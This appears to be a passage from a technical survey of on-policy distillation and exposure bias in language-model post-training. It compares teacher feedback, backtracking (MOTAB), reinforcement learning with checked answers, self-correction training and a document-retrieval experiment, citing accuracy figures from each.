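By 2026, on-policy distillation (OPD) had become a routine part of post-training. The developers of MiMo and GLM-5 adopted it, and in July LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) described adding it to a training framework, where users can run it alone or with reinforcement learning. In a first experiment, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy, using only the teacher's probabilities as its training signal.

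### When the teacher has to continue the student's text

A teacher is also a language model, and a weaker student's text may be as unfamiliar to it as a model's own mistakes are to that model. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reversed exposure bias". This problem undermines DAgger's assumption that the expert is right in every situation the learner reaches.

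Thinking Machines Lab's post contains an example, though it doesn't use the term. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher model, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. But it gave the wrong final answer a high probability, because that answer followed from the preceding text.

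Wang and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter student with two teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. In text the student wrote, it gave the tokens higher probabilities than the teachers did. As that text grew longer, the teachers' predictions differed more from those they made on their own text.

Neither result shows that the teacher had become unreliable. The first would hold for any student that differs from its teacher, because the average gap between their log probabilities on the student's samples is the reverse KL, which is never negative. The second is also expected, because the likely next words differ once two texts have diverged.

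*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how accurately a teacher model could finish student solutions that were cut off at different points. The longer the student's part, the closer the teacher's accuracy fell to the student's own. Even a perfect expert might have been unable to correct some of these solutions, but either way, the teacher's predictions at late positions offer little guidance towards a correct answer.

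The same paper tested which parts of an answer matter for training, using a student with 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. Feedback on only the first 30% of each answer worked as well as feedback on all of it, but the student learned almost nothing from feedback on only the last 30%. Worse feedback from the teacher late in an answer would explain this, but so would the structure of the answers. The opening of a solution usually settles the approach, and most later tokens follow from the reasoning already written.

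The paper's remedy reduces the weight of each token as disagreement builds up. If $a_k$ is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities for token $k$, the weight at position $t$ is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |a_k|}{\sum_{k<T} |a_k|}$$

which falls from 1 at the start of the answer to 0 at the end. With a 4-billion-parameter student, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps, but only from 48.0% to 49.7% by the end. The weighting therefore made training faster more than it improved the final model.

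Another result in the paper suggests that on-policy distillation may not fully remove exposure bias. When the student's accuracy stopped improving, the divergence between student and teacher on the student's own text had fallen by only about 20%.

### Going back to the last good step

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, called MOTAB, prevents the teacher from having to continue badly flawed text. It builds training examples as follows:

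- The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher scores each step by the typical probability it gives the step's tokens. The passing score is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may then be reasonable.
- When a step fails, the algorithm looks back for the sharpest drop in score, because the real error may have come earlier. The teacher writes a correct continuation from just before that point.
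- The training example keeps the student's flawed steps, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's correction.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these examples follows. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 4-billion-parameter student with Qwen3-32B as its teacher.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.2% | 31.7% | 85.6% |
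| Teacher corrects the failed step without going back | 30.8% | 27.9% | 82.8% |
| Student's flawed steps left out | 32.1% | 29.6% | 83.6% |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone gave 21.3% on AIME 2024 and 24.2% on AIME 2025. Going back helped on all three tests, which supports the idea that teachers give worse guidance after flawed text. But the differences are modest. With 30 AIME problems and eight attempts at each, the drop from 34.2% to 30.8% is eight answers out of 240.

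A smaller comparison also suggests that reversed exposure bias does limited harm. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, a form of on-policy distillation without backtracking scored 32.9% on AIME 2024 and 79.2% on MATH500, while MOTAB scored 33.8% and 79.0%. MOTAB's main advantage in this comparison was efficiency.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Some tasks need no teacher because a program can check the result. For example, a model might write several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one. As in REINFORCE, training then raises the probability of solutions that score better than usual and lowers the probability of the others.

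The model generates all the prefixes itself, so it trains on prefixes like those it will have to continue in use. If it makes an error, corrects it and still reaches the right answer, training makes that recovery more probable. Teacher forcing on flawless solutions gives it no examples of recovery to learn from. This difference may help explain why Sinha and colleagues' thinking models stayed accurate after a history full of errors.

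However, the checker never supplies a correct next token. Every token in a solution shares the same reward, so one wrong sum at the end of a 500-token solution lowers the probability of all 500 tokens, including the correct ones. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake becomes more probable along with the correction. The useful tokens stand out only over many samples, because they occur more often in the solutions that succeed. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a checked answer provides a fixed number of bits of information however long the text is, whereas the information from a teacher's feedback grows with the number of tokens.

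Reinforcement learning also can't reward a solution that the model never produces. On the 25-arm path-finding graphs, for instance, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had no successes to reinforce at first. As Xie and colleagues argue, rewarding correct answers also pushes a model towards certainty even where it should be unsure, and training the model on its own text doesn't prevent this.

Agarwal and colleagues combined the two kinds of feedback by training a summariser on both a teacher's probabilities and a reward for agreeing with the source article. Its summaries were more factually consistent than those of its much larger teacher. A student that only copied the teacher would have been unlikely to achieve this.

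### Learning to correct mistakes

Another approach trains the model to repair its errors. In *SequenceMatch* (2023), Cundy and Ermon added a backspace to the tokens that a model can generate. After "So long and thanks for your the", a backspace would delete "the" and leave a prefix that occurs in human writing. Unlike maximum likelihood, the training objective also depends on sequences that the model generates but the data doesn't contain. Cundy and Ermon reported improvements over maximum likelihood in text generation and arithmetic.

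A model can also learn to correct a mistake later in the same output. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Some solutions contained a wrong step, then a marker for going back, then the right step. These models solved more problems than models trained on flawless solutions. Fine-tuning on such examples worked much less well for a model first trained only on flawless solutions, which suggests that correction is a separate skill that takes a lot of practice. A program inserted the mistakes, so the models trained on general errors rather than the ones they tended to make.

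In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues asked a Gemini model to check and revise its answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of correction wasn't enough to solve this, partly because the examples contained different mistakes from those the model made after training, and partly because models tended to give their best answer first and then barely change it.

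Their reinforcement-learning method therefore had the model revise its own current answers. The first stage rewarded good second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. The second stage gave a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. After training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The model learned to correct itself, but most of the final improvement over the original model's first attempt came from better first answers.

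MOTAB's training examples combine a student model's own mistakes with a teacher's corrections. Leaving out the mistakes lowered accuracy by about two points on each test, which is modest but consistent support for including them. Shen and colleagues propose a simpler change but don't test it. They would give more weight in supervised fine-tuning to the tokens that bring a flawed text back on course.

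### Own prefixes, denser feedback or a better teacher

In on-policy distillation, the model trains on its own text and gets feedback on every token, often from a stronger model. Only training on its own text directly addresses exposure bias, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show how much harm exposure bias had been doing.

Thinking Machines Lab largely isolated the benefit of denser feedback in one experiment. It trained a Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, and distillation reached the same performance in fewer than 10. Both methods trained on the model's own text, and the teacher was no larger than the student, so neither factor can explain the difference. But denser feedback may not explain all of it, because the first model also had to find a good way of solving the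 problems, while the second only had to copy it.

The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model either. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and gives only the teacher the correct answer and a list of subtasks, so its advantage comes entirely from its prompt. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79% after the model was trained on company documents. On-policy distillation from an earlier version of the model brought the score back up to 83%.

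Training on a model's own text without any feedback does not help. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples, the model got worse at following instructions. The updates should in theory average out to zero, since the samples already follow the model's distribution, but each batch is slightly unrepresentative, so the model drifts.

Measuring the benefit of training on the model's own prefixes requires keeping the teacher and the type of feedback the same. Agarwal and colleagues did this while varying the share of student-written text from none to all. Training entirely on the student's text worked best for translation, and accuracy on arithmetic generally rose with the share once it was above a quarter. This is good evidence for on-policy training, but some of the gain could have come from more varied training data, because the student kept writing new answers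 while the fixed dataset for arithmetic had only about 5,300 solutions.

Jang and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. Switching from supervised to on-policy distillation raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 33.4% to 35.1%, but lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt on a programming test from 26.8% to 22.9%. Keeping the student's text but using a target partway between the teacher's and the student's probabilities raised the scores to 39.9% and 29.0%. The choice of target therefore affected the scores more than the choice of prefixes did.

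The cleanest experiment concerns document search rather than text generation. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find, one at a time, the passages needed to answer a question, adding each to its input before looking for the next. The correct target is always the first needed passage still missing, so the researchers could change half of the training prefixes and leave everything else the same.

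| Half of the training prefixes | Questions with all needed passages in the top five |
|---|---|
| Correct passages only (teacher forcing) | 44.6% |
| Correct passages with random wrong ones added | 47.9% |
| The model's own results, collected once | 48.4% |
| The model's own results, collected again in every pass | 50.5% |

More than half of the improvement came from training on wrong passages of any kind. Bengio and colleagues similarly got part of scheduled sampling's gain from random words. Most of the rest came from updating the passages to reflect the model's current mistakes. But each row is a single run, and the full method averaged 49.3% over five runs, so the benefit of updating may be smaller than it appears in the table.

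Qiu and colleagues also confirmed that the on-policy model's improvement was in recovering from wrong passages. They gave both models the same prefixes. After correct passages, the teacher-forced model found a needed passage next 67% of the time and the on-policy model 69%. After one wrong passage, the rates were 25% and 36%, and after two or more, 15% and 29%.

Deleting only the wrong passages from the flawed prefixes raised the teacher-forced model's success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%, so its own mistakes had lowered the rate by about 11 points. The same deletion raised the on-policy model's rate by only 2 points. This experiment comes close to the test that text generation still lacks. It shows that exposure bias was real in this system and that on-policy training removed most of it. But the teacher-forced model made mistakes very often. By the third step of the longest questions, 70% of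 its prefixes contained a wrong passage, so a large language model that rarely makes mistakes would gain less from on-policy training.
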